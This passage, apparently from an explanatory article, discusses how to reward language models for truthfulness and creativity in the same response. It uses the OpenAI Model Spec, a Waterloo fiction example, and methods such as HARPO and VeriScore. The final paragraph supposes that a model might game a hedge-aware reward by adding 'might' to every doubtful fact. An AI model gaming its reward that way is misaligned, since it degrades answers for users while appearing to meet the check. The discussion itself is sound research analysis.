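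The same document encourages models to take some risks in creative work and avoid the most predictable option, without sacrificing truthfulness. It therefore applies both standards to one model and relies on the model to recognize what the user expects.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Under one of them, honesty and transparency, a model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

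In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the versions of the Model Spec similar in philosophy and practice. He contrasts OpenAI's rules for action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more.

These documents describe intended behavior, which a model may not match. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

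### Requests that need both standards

Some requests call for fact and invention in the same text. Suppose a user asks for a scene from a novel set on the eve of the Battle of Waterloo. The model writes 15 statements about an invented soldier and five about the battle, one of which gives the wrong year. Checking all 20 against a history of the battle gives a factual precision of 20% (4/20), because the soldier isn't in the history. Checking only the five about the battle gives 80% and flags only the wrong year.

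HARPO's gate would handle this scene badly. If it checked the scene against the history, it would withhold the writing reward because the soldier isn't in that source, even if the year were right. If the developer turned off the check for all fiction, the model would not be penalized for the wrong year. FLAME has the same weakness because it classifies whole instructions as factual or creative. HARPO's training and test prompts came from separate collections for each kind of task, so its results don't show how well a model can meet both standards in the same response.

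A better reward would check only the statements that readers are likely to take as history. VeriScore selects verifiable claims, so it is a possible starting point. But a novelist may want an invented order from the Duke of Wellington, and that claim is also verifiable in principle. Someone writing an alternate history may even want the wrong side to win. The checker would therefore need to take the request into account, as well as the text, when selecting statements to check.

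When a user asks for a speculative research idea, such as a new hypothesis about why a drug works, the hypothesis may turn out to be false, but the papers and measurements that support it should be real. An invented paper would make a weak idea look well founded. The model can use its wording to separate speculation from evidence. In one example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks why one company wants to buy another, and the recommended answer first gives the reported reasons, then adds what "might" also be a reason.

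A reward could follow the same distinction and check only the claims the model presents as established. The model could then add "might" to every doubtful fact, including facts it could have stated plainly or left out. This would be another form of reward hacking, so the reward would also have to penalize unnecessary hedging.
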